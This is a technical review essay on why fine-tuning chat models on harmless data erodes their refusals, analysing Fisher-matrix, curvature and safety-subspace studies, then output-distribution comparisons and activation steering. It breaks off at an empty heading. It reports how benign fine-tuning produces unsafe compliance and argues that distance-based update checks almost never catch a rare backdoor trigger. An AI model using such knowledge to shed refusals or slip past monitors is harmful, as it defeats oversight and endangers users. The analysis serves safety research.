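Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B with Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Screening the data for toxicity does little to prevent the problem, because there is nothing toxic to remove. Two studies from 2026 use the Fisher matrix to explain the loss of refusals, but so far the matrix has been more useful for describing it than for explaining it. Both studies assume that refusals depend on a small number of directions in weight space, but their accounts differ on whether training a model to refuse makes those directions sharp or flat. Another study gives reasons to doubt that any such directions are specific to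 safety.

### How much safety is lost

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in two chat models. They gave some copies extra training on harmful requests paired with refusals, then fine-tuned every copy on 100 examples from Alpaca. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a standard set of harmful requests, along with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%.

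| Model | Unsafe answers, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama with 256 extra refusals | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen with 256 extra refusals | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

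Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen. But Llama lost 14 to 16 points, about a third of its margin over random guessing, so some of its loss of safety may be part of a wider decline.

There are several rival explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data, movement out of a "safe basin" around the aligned weights, and a conflict between the best weights for the new task and the best weights for safety. Other researchers blame a few unusual examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful training data. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, ranked in two ways. The models still gave unsafe answers to 53–71% of the harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples, so choosing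 examples carefully can reduce the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The idea of using the Fisher matrix to mark the weights that an old skill needs comes from elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced this penalty on weight changes. To learn task B without forgetting task A, a network minimises

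loss on B + ½λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ\* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The penalty has a Bayesian justification. What the network learned from A is a probability distribution over weights, and the method approximates this by a bell curve that is narrow wherever Fᵢ is large.

For example, suppose two weights start at 0 with Fisher entries of 100 and 1, and the loss on B is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights to 1, which raises the loss on A by 50.5. With λ = 0.1, elastic weight consolidation ends near w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 1.80. The loss on A rises by 1.6, while the loss on B falls from 2 to about 0.02.

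Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on ten Atari games in turn. Without it, the network never learned to play more than one game. To check whether the Fisher matrix measures how important each weight is, they also added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. As expected, the noise did less harm when they made it smaller for weights with large Fisher entries. But noise in directions that should have had no effect, according to their Fisher estimate, did as much harm as this tailored noise. The estimate was more reliable for finding important weights than for finding weights that were safe to change.

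To apply the method to refusals, one can treat refusing as task A and the new fine-tuning data as task B. The result then depends heavily on the labels used to compute the Fisher matrix, and van de Ven notes that the original paper doesn't specify how to compute it. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analyse the common version that uses the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the correct label, so the weights behind a well-learned refusal can look unimportant. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the logits before computing the gradients, which improved results on several benchmarks, although the resulting matrix is no longer a Fisher matrix.

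### A curved path into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the puzzle that fine-tuning on unrelated data can weaken refusals, although the geometry of high-dimensional spaces suggests it should barely affect them. If refusals depend on 100 directions out of a billion, a random update has on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

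Their answer is that fine-tuning may start by avoiding the sensitive directions but curve into them later. They define a skill such as refusing by a distribution of ideal answers, and measure damage by the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. If the starting model matches the ideal distribution exactly, the damage is a KL divergence, which for a small change d in the weights is about ½ dᵀF d. Here F is the Fisher matrix computed on prompts that test the skill. They then set three conditions:

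- F has a few large eigenvalues, and the others add up to almost nothing.
- The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in the directions with large eigenvalues. Its size there is at most ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards those directions with a strength of at least γ.

The bending comes from H, the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and the steps are very small, the weights move by

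−t g + ½t² Hg + terms of order t³

The number γ is the length of the sensitive part of Hg, measured by the Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues combine two bounds, in which drift is the Fisher length of the movement along the sensitive directions:

drift ≥ ½γt² − εt − terms of order t³

damage ≥ ½ × drift² − terms of third order in the size of the movement

With ε and γ measured in the same units, they conclude that damage grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴.

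A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose a and b start at 0, the log-odds of refusing are 3 + b, and the fine-tuning loss near the start is −a + 0.1ab. At first only a changes. As a grows, lowering b also starts to reduce the loss, so b reaches about −0.05t² after training time t. The log-odds have fallen by 0.05 at t = 1, by 0.2 at t = 2 and by 0.8 at t = 4. While the changes are small, each doubling of t multiplies the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned refusal probabilities by about 16.

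### Gaps in the argument

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under these conditions. Their proof does not establish this, for several reasons.

The argument requires the starting model to be optimal, but real models already give some unsafe answers before fine-tuning. An appendix relaxes this requirement by assuming the lower bound on damage that optimality was used to derive.

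The argument also holds only for small changes, and the loss of safety in practice is large. If a model refuses with probability 0.999 and fine-tuning lowers this to 0.5, the log-odds fall by 6.9. For a change of this size, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.024 nats, but the real value is 0.69, nearly 30 times as much.

Even within the local region, the bound on drift is negative until t = 2ε/γ, so it gives no information about the start of training. In the two-weight example, adding −0.05b to the loss gives b ≈ 0.05t − 0.05t², which rises at first but is back near zero at t = 1, exactly 2ε/γ. At that point the model refuses as often as it did at the start.

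The most serious gap is in the last step, which subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴. For small t, the error can be larger than the term. For example, suppose the log-odds of refusing are 3 + b + 0.05a² and the loss is again −a + 0.1ab. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same as before, so all three conditions hold with ε = 0. But the conditions don't account for how the model's outputs curve as the weights move, and here the growth in 0.05a² nearly cancels the drift in b. At t = 4 the log-odds have changed by about 0.03 instead of 0.8, and the damage doesn't grow like t⁴.

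Part of the argument still holds. Curvature can bend the fine-tuning path into sensitive directions that its first steps avoided, so checking only the first gradient can miss them. We need experiments to tell whether this effect is large in a language model.

The fourth-power law also fits sudden failures less well than Springer and colleagues suggest. It predicts that a sixteenth of the final damage has occurred halfway through a run. If fine-tuning instead moves the model directly into a sensitive direction, damage grows like t² and reaches a quarter of its final level by the same point. Springer and colleagues cite evidence that refusals can drop sharply within five gradient steps, and direct movement is the simpler explanation for such an early drop.

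### The overlap score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They used 100 safe answers to estimate a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. Their overlap score is dᵀF d, where F is the Fisher matrix and d is the compressed weight change from fine-tuning. This is twice the usual estimate of KL divergence.

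Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
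| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The two bad-advice datasets, which resemble those used to study emergent misalignment, had overlap scores similar to that of the openly harmful data, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The score did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data, although the selected examples did far more damage to LLaMA than random Alpaca examples did. The mathematics dataset is also a problem for the score, because it was in the low-scoring group but did nearly as much damage to Qwen as the bad advice did.

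The score had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix misses, or that curvature matters more when updates are restricted. They tested neither explanation. Fine-tuning LLaMA with LoRA on mathematics or dialogue summaries didn't raise harmfulness at all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is inevitable.

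Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it can be computed only after fine-tuning, because it needs the final weights. By then, one can simply test the model. The score also depends on an update's size as well as its direction, so doubling every weight change quadruples the score. Fine-tuning on bad advice might score highly just because it moves the weights further. Comparing updates of equal length would show whether the sensitive directions matter.

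The experiments support the score better than they support the theory. The Fisher matrices had a few dominant eigenvalues, as the theory requires, but each matrix was built from 100 gradients, so at most 100 of its 4,096 eigenvalues could be nonzero. Springer and colleagues did not measure how damage grows with training time. They also did not measure γ, because they thought the necessary curvature calculation would take too much computation. Computing the full Hessian is indeed impractical, but γ depends only on the vector Hg, which can be estimated by taking a small step along g and measuring how the gradient changes. The average squared dot product of Hg with the refusal gradients then gives the squared Fisher length of Hg.

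### Flat after alignment, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues describe the aligned model differently. They measured the sharpness of each block of weights as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix. They did this for safety using 100 harmful requests from their refusal training data, with the refusals as labels, and for comparison using 100 science questions, with the correct answers as labels.

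In the original model, curvature was more concentrated for safety than for science. The sharpest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for safety, compared with 27% for science. Training on 10,000 refusals then lowered safety sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one block, the final layer's MLP output matrix. In a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised sharpness in that block only 1.2-fold.

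Guo and colleagues conclude that alignment trains a model to respond to harmful requests with refusals, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage of this process. The model can still detect a harmful request, but this no longer leads it to refuse.

Their choice of labels makes the curvature results hard to interpret. They used the empirical Fisher, with refusals from the aligned model's training data as labels. As a model learns those refusals, their gradients shrink even if nothing else changes. If their probability rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the empirical Fisher would fall a hundredfold and the true Fisher only about fivefold. Fine-tuning then makes the refusals less likely, which increases the gradients again. If their probability fell from 0.95 to 0.83, the empirical Fisher would rise about 11-fold and the true Fisher only about threefold. The comparison with science has the same weakness,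 because that model's answers changed less, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 77.4%.

This effect probably can't explain the whole pattern. A simple change in the model's confidence would scale the gradients in every layer together, but sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last one. Guo and colleagues may therefore have found a real local change whose size is uncertain. Recomputing the curvature with labels drawn from each model would help settle this and take little extra computation.

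A deeper problem with sharpness as the explanation is that the aligned model was about a hundred times flatter than the original, so small changes should have affected its refusals much less. Yet fine-tuning raised its rate of unsafe answers by 60 points, compared with 69 for the original. Low curvature gave it little protection, perhaps because a model that refuses with near certainty is locally flat but becomes more sensitive as its confidence falls. Guo and colleagues also measured the sharpening in the final layer after refusals had weakened, so we can't assume it caused the loss.

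### Do the refusals survive inside the model?

Guo and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the model still represents refusals. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for typical refusal and compliance words. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Copying the final-layer activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores for the first word of the answer. Copying in the other direction removed the aligned model's preference for refusing.

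These figures reveal little about where in the network the damage occurred. Only a normalisation step and one matrix separate the final-layer activation from the output, so copying that activation almost copies the output itself and would give a result near 100% wherever the damage was. Patching earlier layers is a better test, and there the effect grew with depth, which is some evidence that late layers matter. However, the researchers patched only the position that produces the first word, so later layers could still use the fine-tuned activations at every other position in the prompt.

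Training on just ten refusal examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology also reduced unsafe answers, without any training. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained with 10,000.

Fast recovery is consistent with the model having kept most of what it needs to refuse. But apologies usually lead into refusals in ordinary text, so a model needs no special safety mechanism to continue an apology with a refusal. As a control, the same ten examples could be given to a model that had never learned to refuse. If they worked equally well there, fast recovery would be little evidence of what survives fine-tuning.

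Guo and colleagues also tried to limit the damage, and found that restricting the update with LoRA worked better than training for flatness. After 100 examples, Llama gave unsafe answers to 2–25% of the requests with LoRA, compared with 42–78% with flatness training. The rate with LoRA rose to 31–59% after 5,000 examples. LoRA also preserved nearly all of Llama's MMLU score at 100 examples, so it may protect refusals mainly by changing the whole model less.

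### Are there separate safety directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question the assumption that safety has its own directions. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model and found the main directions of the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should change the weights along them more than harmless fine-tuning does.

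The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. For both kinds of update, this part was about as large as the part in random directions, but it had more effect on behaviour, both beneficial and harmful. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions.

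| Model | Directions kept | Gain in mathematics | Rise in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Main | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Random | 21% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | Main | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 30% | 10% |

In Qwen, the main directions roughly doubled both the harmful and the mathematical effects, which supports the view that they serve learning in general. In Llama 2, they more than tripled the harmful effect but increased the mathematical one by only about a third, which fits that view less well. Some directions may therefore matter more to safety, though these ratios are rough because the scores are rounded.

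Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the update in the main directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, without a correspondingly larger gain in safety. When they compared the main directions of different updates, harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematical fine-tuning than with the reversal of alignment, the opposite of what a shared safety subspace would suggest.

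None of this directly refutes a theory based on the Fisher matrix. The main directions of a weight difference show where training moved the weights furthest, and these can be quite different from the directions the Fisher matrix identifies, in which a small movement would change the outputs most. The training that turns a base model into an aligned one also teaches it to follow instructions, so the main directions would reflect general skills even if safety had a few directions of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by repeating the tests on models tuned only for safety, with similar results.

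They accept that changing a particular direction in a model's activations can turn refusals on or off. But they object to the stronger claim that a fixed set of directions encodes safety, keeps that role during further training and can be protected without affecting other abilities.

### Which experiment would decide?

The disagreement between Springer and Guo is partly about scale. A few directions can dominate the Fisher matrix even when all its eigenvalues are small, so safety curvature could be concentrated in a few directions and still be low. But Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to high curvature in the aligned model, while Guo and colleagues find that curvature is low there and rises later. Measuring the true Fisher on the same harmful prompts before alignment, after alignment and at every step of fine-tuning would show which description is right, and whether curvature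 in the last layer rises before or after refusals fail.

Guo's account is easy to test by copying weights between models, and unlike with patching the final activation, the result could contradict it. If fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late MLP blocks, copying just those weights back from the aligned model should restore most refusals while keeping most of the new skill. Copying back an equal number of weights from earlier layers should restore far fewer refusals.

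To test Springer's account against Ponkshe's, one would have to change the training itself. At each step, one could remove the part of the update that lies in the sharpest Fisher directions for refusals, recomputing those directions as the model changes. One control would remove an equally large part of the update in random directions, and another would keep using the refusal directions computed at the start of training. If Springer is right, removing the recomputed directions should preserve refusals with little loss of performance on the new task, while removing the fixed ones should stop working as the training path curves. If Ponkshe is right, any removal that preserves refusals should also slow learning substantially. The test prompts would have to differ from those used to compute the Fisher matrix.

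## Can networks be compared by their output distributions?

Networks with different architectures are easier to compare by their predictions than by their weights or activations, which do not correspond across the networks and so give no direct measure of distance. If two image classifiers assign probabilities to the same labels for the same photographs, their output distributions lie in the same space, even if the networks differ internally. Researchers use distances in that space to follow training, map large collections of models and look for changes after an update.

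### Direct and relational comparisons

Two networks can be compared directly by measuring the distance between their output distributions for each input and averaging the results. This requires both models to have the same possible outputs, but language models often divide text into different tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) avoids this problem by using the probabilities of whole texts. It represents each of 1,018 models as a point whose coordinates are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of texts. With suitable centring and scaling, the squared distance between two points approximates the KL divergence between the models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies the same method to models during training and to quantised models, whose weights are stored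 less precisely.

A relational comparison measures the distance between one model's predictions for every pair of prompts, does the same for a second model, and checks whether the two sets of distances have the same order. Suppose three pairs of prompts are 0.4, 2.1 and 2.8 apart in one model and 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5 apart in another. The rank correlation is 1, although the distances are about twice as large in the first model. The method needs no shared vocabulary because it only measures distances within each model, but it can miss large differences between models.

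Other correlations have the same weakness. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two simple word-frequency models that differ only in temperature, which controls how strongly probability concentrates on common words. Their log-probabilities would be almost perfectly correlated. The study therefore uses KL divergence to compare models trained from different random seeds.

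### Training paths in prediction space

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) used direct comparisons to follow networks during training. The researchers trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations covered six architectures with 0.3 to 44 million parameters, three optimisers, and various batch sizes, learning rates, kinds of regularisation and random seeds. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

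The team measured the Bhattacharyya distance between every two models:

distance = −average over images of log Σ √( p(y) q(y) )

For a single image, the sum is the cosine of half the Fisher-Rao distance. The logarithm matters when there are many images. If the sum is 0.99 on each of 50,000 images for one pair of models and 0.999 for another, the products of the sums are about 10^−218 and 10^−22. A distance based on the product would make both pairs of models look almost completely different. The Bhattacharyya distances are 0.010 and 0.001, which still differ by a factor of ten.

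Mao and colleagues mapped the models using intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which centres the table of distances and uses its main eigenvectors as axes. Some eigenvalues are negative, and separation along those axes reduces the squared distance. Two models that are 3 units apart on a positive axis and 3 on a negative one have a distance of zero, although they look far apart on the map. The second axis for CIFAR-10 was negative, so apparent distances on that map can be misleading.

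The team measured how well a few axes preserve the table by the "explained stress", which is 100% for a perfect match.

| Predictions compared | Number of models | First 3 axes | First 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 792 | 84% | 96% |

The networks explored a tiny part of the full space for the CIFAR-10 training images, which has 450,000 dimensions. Architecture affected a network's path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved along it faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when they trained on the correct ones.

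Some of this similarity comes from the design of the experiment. Most networks start by giving every label about the same probability, and successful training leads them all to predict the correct labels, so the shared endpoints are expected. The similarity of the path between them is a real finding, because the intermediate predictions could have differed greatly.

The solutions differed more on test images. Among networks with at most 10% training error, the final distance from the correct labels was at most 0.02 on training images but reached 0.58 on test images. Since this distance is half the cross-entropy loss, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label was at least 96% on training images but as low as 31% on test images. The median test error was 9.6% for large residual networks and 39.7% for fully connected ones. Networks with the same architecture tended to make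 the same mistakes.

### Why are the paths so similar?

A path can look low-dimensional even if it is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a few principal components capture most of the variance of a long random walk in many dimensions. The variance along successive components falls in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first three account for about 83% of the total. Their result concerns paths through weight space, but it is a reason not to conclude much from one network's low-dimensional path. It doesn't explain why thousands of networks share a path, because independent random walks would head in different directions.

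In *Picture of the space of typical learnable tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues also found low-dimensional paths for other tasks and ways of learning, but wrote that "we don't fully understand why". In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) have since argued that the low dimensionality comes from the data. Deep networks can fit random labels, so a limit on what they can represent is not a good explanation.

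Linear regression shows how data could have this effect. Gradient descent reduces the error along each main direction of the data at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, which measures how much the inputs vary along it. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.5. After ten steps, training has removed 99.9% of the error in the first direction, 40% in the second, 5% in the third and 0.5% in the fourth. The predictions have moved mainly in two directions, although the model could move them in all four. The eigenvalues of image, text and sound data also fall steeply. Mao and colleagues show that the number of dimensions also depends on the size of the initial weights and the length of training.

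Their proofs cover linear models and related methods, not deep networks. However, they trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found paths quite similar to those of deep networks. A map built from the linear models alone preserved the distances between all the models almost as well as a map built from all of them. Linear classifiers can't compute the nonlinear features that deep networks use, so a shared path is weak evidence that two networks work the same way internally.

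### Agreement between language models

Picozzi used relational comparisons on ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models included transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, and used four different tokenizers. Each model predicted the next token for 200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, which gave a table of 19,900 Fisher-Rao distances per model, one for each pair of sentences. The average rank correlation between two models' tables was 0.88. For tables of cosine distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last.

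The agreement between outputs survived several controls:

- Removing the part explained by the spelling of the prompts, or by a simple model of short word sequences, left at least 98% of it.
- Shuffling the prompts in one table reduced the correlation to about 0.001, so chance explains almost none of it.
- Replacing each next-token distribution with the distribution of the next byte, which all the models share, gave 0.91 for models with different tokenizers.

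Other distance measures can replace Fisher-Rao with little loss of agreement. In one comparison, average agreement was 0.952 with Fisher-Rao, 0.947 with Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) and 0.935 with total variation, which adds up the changes in probability.

The size of the gap between outputs and activations depends on the method. On 160 prompts built from templates, rank correlation gave 0.935 for outputs and 0.755 for activations, whereas centred kernel alignment, another common similarity score, gave 0.975 and 0.935. Cosine distances between activations also depend on the coordinates, so part of the gap may come from a poor way of comparing activations.

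Two models can have high agreement and still make noticeably different predictions. Across ten pairs of models with the same tokenizer, the median Fisher-Rao distance between the two models' predictions for the same prompt ranged from about 0.6 to 1.45, out of a maximum of π. A distance of 0.6 is the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 78% of the time.

### How much follows from predicting the same text?

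If every model predicted text perfectly, all their tables would be identical. Picozzi proves an approximate version of this for models with the same possible outputs. Let ε be a model's excess loss, meaning the average KL divergence from the true next-token distribution to the model's. The proof measures the distance between two distributions as the straight line between their square-root points on the unit sphere, which is at most √2. For models A and B,

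average squared difference between their tables ≤ 4(ε_A + ε_B)

As both models approach the true distribution, their tables must therefore converge. But the bound is loose for realistic models. If each has an excess loss of 0.1 nats, the bound is 0.8, while the largest possible difference is 2. Picozzi reports that the worst-case guarantee on ranks is also uninformative for the models tested. The models agree so well because their errors on one prompt are largely unrelated to the pattern of distances to other prompts, a condition the theorem doesn't require.

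Within the Pythia family, whose models share a tokenizer and training data, agreement rises as predictions get closer. The table compares smaller models with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, using distances converted from Picozzi's figures.

| Smaller model | Median Fisher-Rao distance on the same prompt | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.45 | 0.78 |
| 160 million | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 410 million | 0.89 | 0.91 |
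| 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Architecture seems to matter less. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, a transformer, had an agreement of 0.95 with Mamba, a state-space model of the same size. In a controlled test, Picozzi trained three architectures on pairs of artificial languages with known probabilities. The geometry changed with the language almost exactly as expected and hardly changed with the architecture. The test counted only networks that predicted their language accurately, so this result is close to what one would expect from the theorem.

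Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so Picozzi used another language model as a stand-in and removed the agreement that its table could explain. A 70-million-parameter reference model explained 7% of the agreement and a 2.8-billion-parameter one explained 54%. A better reference might explain some of the remaining 46%, and some of the 54% may come from biases that the reference model shares with the models it is compared with, not from the text. Much of the agreement most plausibly comes from learning the same language, but no experiment so far gives an exact share.

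The shared geometry contains some information about meaning. Picozzi described each prompt by its distances from 40 fixed prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of eight topics it was about. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the model it was trained on and 66% on other models, compared with 12.5% by chance. When it used only the part of the geometry specific to one model, accuracy on other models fell to 9%. That model-specific part may matter most for safety, because a fault in one model might not appear in the others.

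### Do similar predictions mean similar representations?

Many language models and classifiers compute a logit as the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for the label. If two such models make exactly the same predictions and use all their dimensions, their final-layer vectors must be the same up to an invertible linear map. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not imply that the vectors are nearly the same up to such a map.

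The proof constructs two models that pick the same top label for every input but arrange the label vectors differently. For example, the vector for "truck" might lie next to "ship" in one model and next to "horse" in the other. Making the label vectors longer pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models, so the other labels hardly affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the linear correlation between the two sets of input vectors stayed near 0.001, where 1 would mean equivalence.

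Nielsen and colleagues saw similar rearrangements in two real CIFAR-10 classifiers with almost equal test losses. This shows that classifiers can perform almost equally well with different representations. It doesn't show that the same is true of classifiers with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1 nats.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average squared difference between logits gives a better guarantee of representational similarity than KL divergence does. If one model gives an unlikely token a probability of 10^−6 and another gives it 10^−9, the KL divergence from the first model to the second is only about 0.000006 nats, but the token's log-odds differ by 6.9. Logit distance counts that difference in full. If no probability is below τ, the squared logit distance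 is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, but for τ = 10^−6 this factor is about 760 million.

The team tested the consequences by training student networks to imitate a teacher network that classified pictures of birds. The team then checked whether a linear probe could predict an attribute such as crest colour from each network's final layer.

| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of the probe |
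|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to match KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained to match logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained to match logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% |

Random guessing would give the probe about 3%. The first student matched the teacher's accuracy but lost almost all the linearly readable information about the attributes. A probe used to monitor a model could therefore fail on a new version that scores just as well. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the choice of distance, since the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The networks' final layer had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models.

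### Checking whether an update changed behaviour

Picozzi suggests comparing successive versions of a model on a fixed set of prompts. Reading the output probabilities directly can reveal changes that a small sample of answers would probably miss, such as a fall in the probability of refusing from 0.999 to 0.99.

A direct comparison suits this purpose better than rank agreement. Suppose an update completely changes the prediction for one of 200 prompts. Only 199 of the 19,900 distances involve that prompt, so the rank correlation between the old and new distance tables can't fall much below 0.94. The changed prompt might be a dangerous request that the model used to refuse, yet the correlation would still be higher than the average agreement between two unrelated models in Picozzi's study.

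Next-token comparisons also cover only the start of an answer. Two models might both begin with "I" and then give opposite replies. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) instead uses the log-probability of a whole response given its prompt. It subtracts the log-probability of the response without the prompt, which focuses the comparison on the prompt's effect. The responses still come from a fixed set, which could lack a new kind of harmful answer.

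Rare triggers are the hardest case. Suppose two models behave identically except on one prompt in a million, where a hidden phrase makes one of them comply with any request. The Fisher-Rao distance on that prompt is at most π, so the average distance is at most π/1,000,000, or about 0.000003. A harmless update that moved every prediction by 0.01 would give an average over 3,000 times as large. KL divergence has no maximum, but even a switch from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance, like the earlier 6.9-nat example, would add only 0.000007 nats to the average.

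Measuring the largest distance instead of the average would reveal the change, but only if the trigger is among the prompts. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million prompts. If the testers suspect a kind of trigger and include it in 1% of their prompts, the average distance can rise to about 0.03, and the prompts responsible will stand out individually.

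The choice of prompts therefore determines what a small distance can show. Mao and colleagues found that as few as 50 training images could reproduce most of the distances between their CIFAR-10 models. So small samples are useful for mapping broad differences between networks, but they would almost never reveal a difference confined to one input in a million.

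## Can the Fisher metric predict the effect of changing activations?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector at one layer. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, more positive or less likely to refuse, without retraining them. It often has side effects, and a vector that works at one layer or on one prompt can fail on another. The Fisher metric predicts the KL divergence that a small change in the activations will cause, and identifies the change that achieves a chosen effect with the least KL divergence. These predictions are accurate for small changes to the next-token distribution, but there is little evidence yet on whether they hold for honesty or whole answers, and even less for refusals.

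### Carrying the metric back to an earlier layer

A language model computes a final activation r and takes its dot product with a vector for each token, which gives that token's logit. Let w be a token's vector and w̄ the average of these vectors under the current prediction. If r moves by a small step e, the token's log-probability changes by about (w − w̄)·e. The Fisher matrix for r averages the square of this change, so it is the covariance of the token vectors:

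H = average of (w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ, over tokens drawn from the current prediction

H is large in directions that separate tokens the model currently finds plausible. Directions that separate only very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing.

Steering usually happens at an earlier layer, so H has to be pulled back, as with weights. If J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, a small step d in the earlier activation moves r by about Jd, which gives

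G = JᵀHJ and KL ≈ ½ dᵀG d

Now suppose a concept has a score β·r, such as the log-odds of "runs" against "run". At the earlier layer, the gradient of this score is q = Jᵀβ. To raise the score by c, the step must satisfy q·d = c, and the step that does so with the smallest predicted KL divergence is

d = c G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

This is the natural gradient, applied to activations instead of weights. Ordinary gradient steering replaces G with the identity matrix, so it moves along q.

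### An example with three tokens

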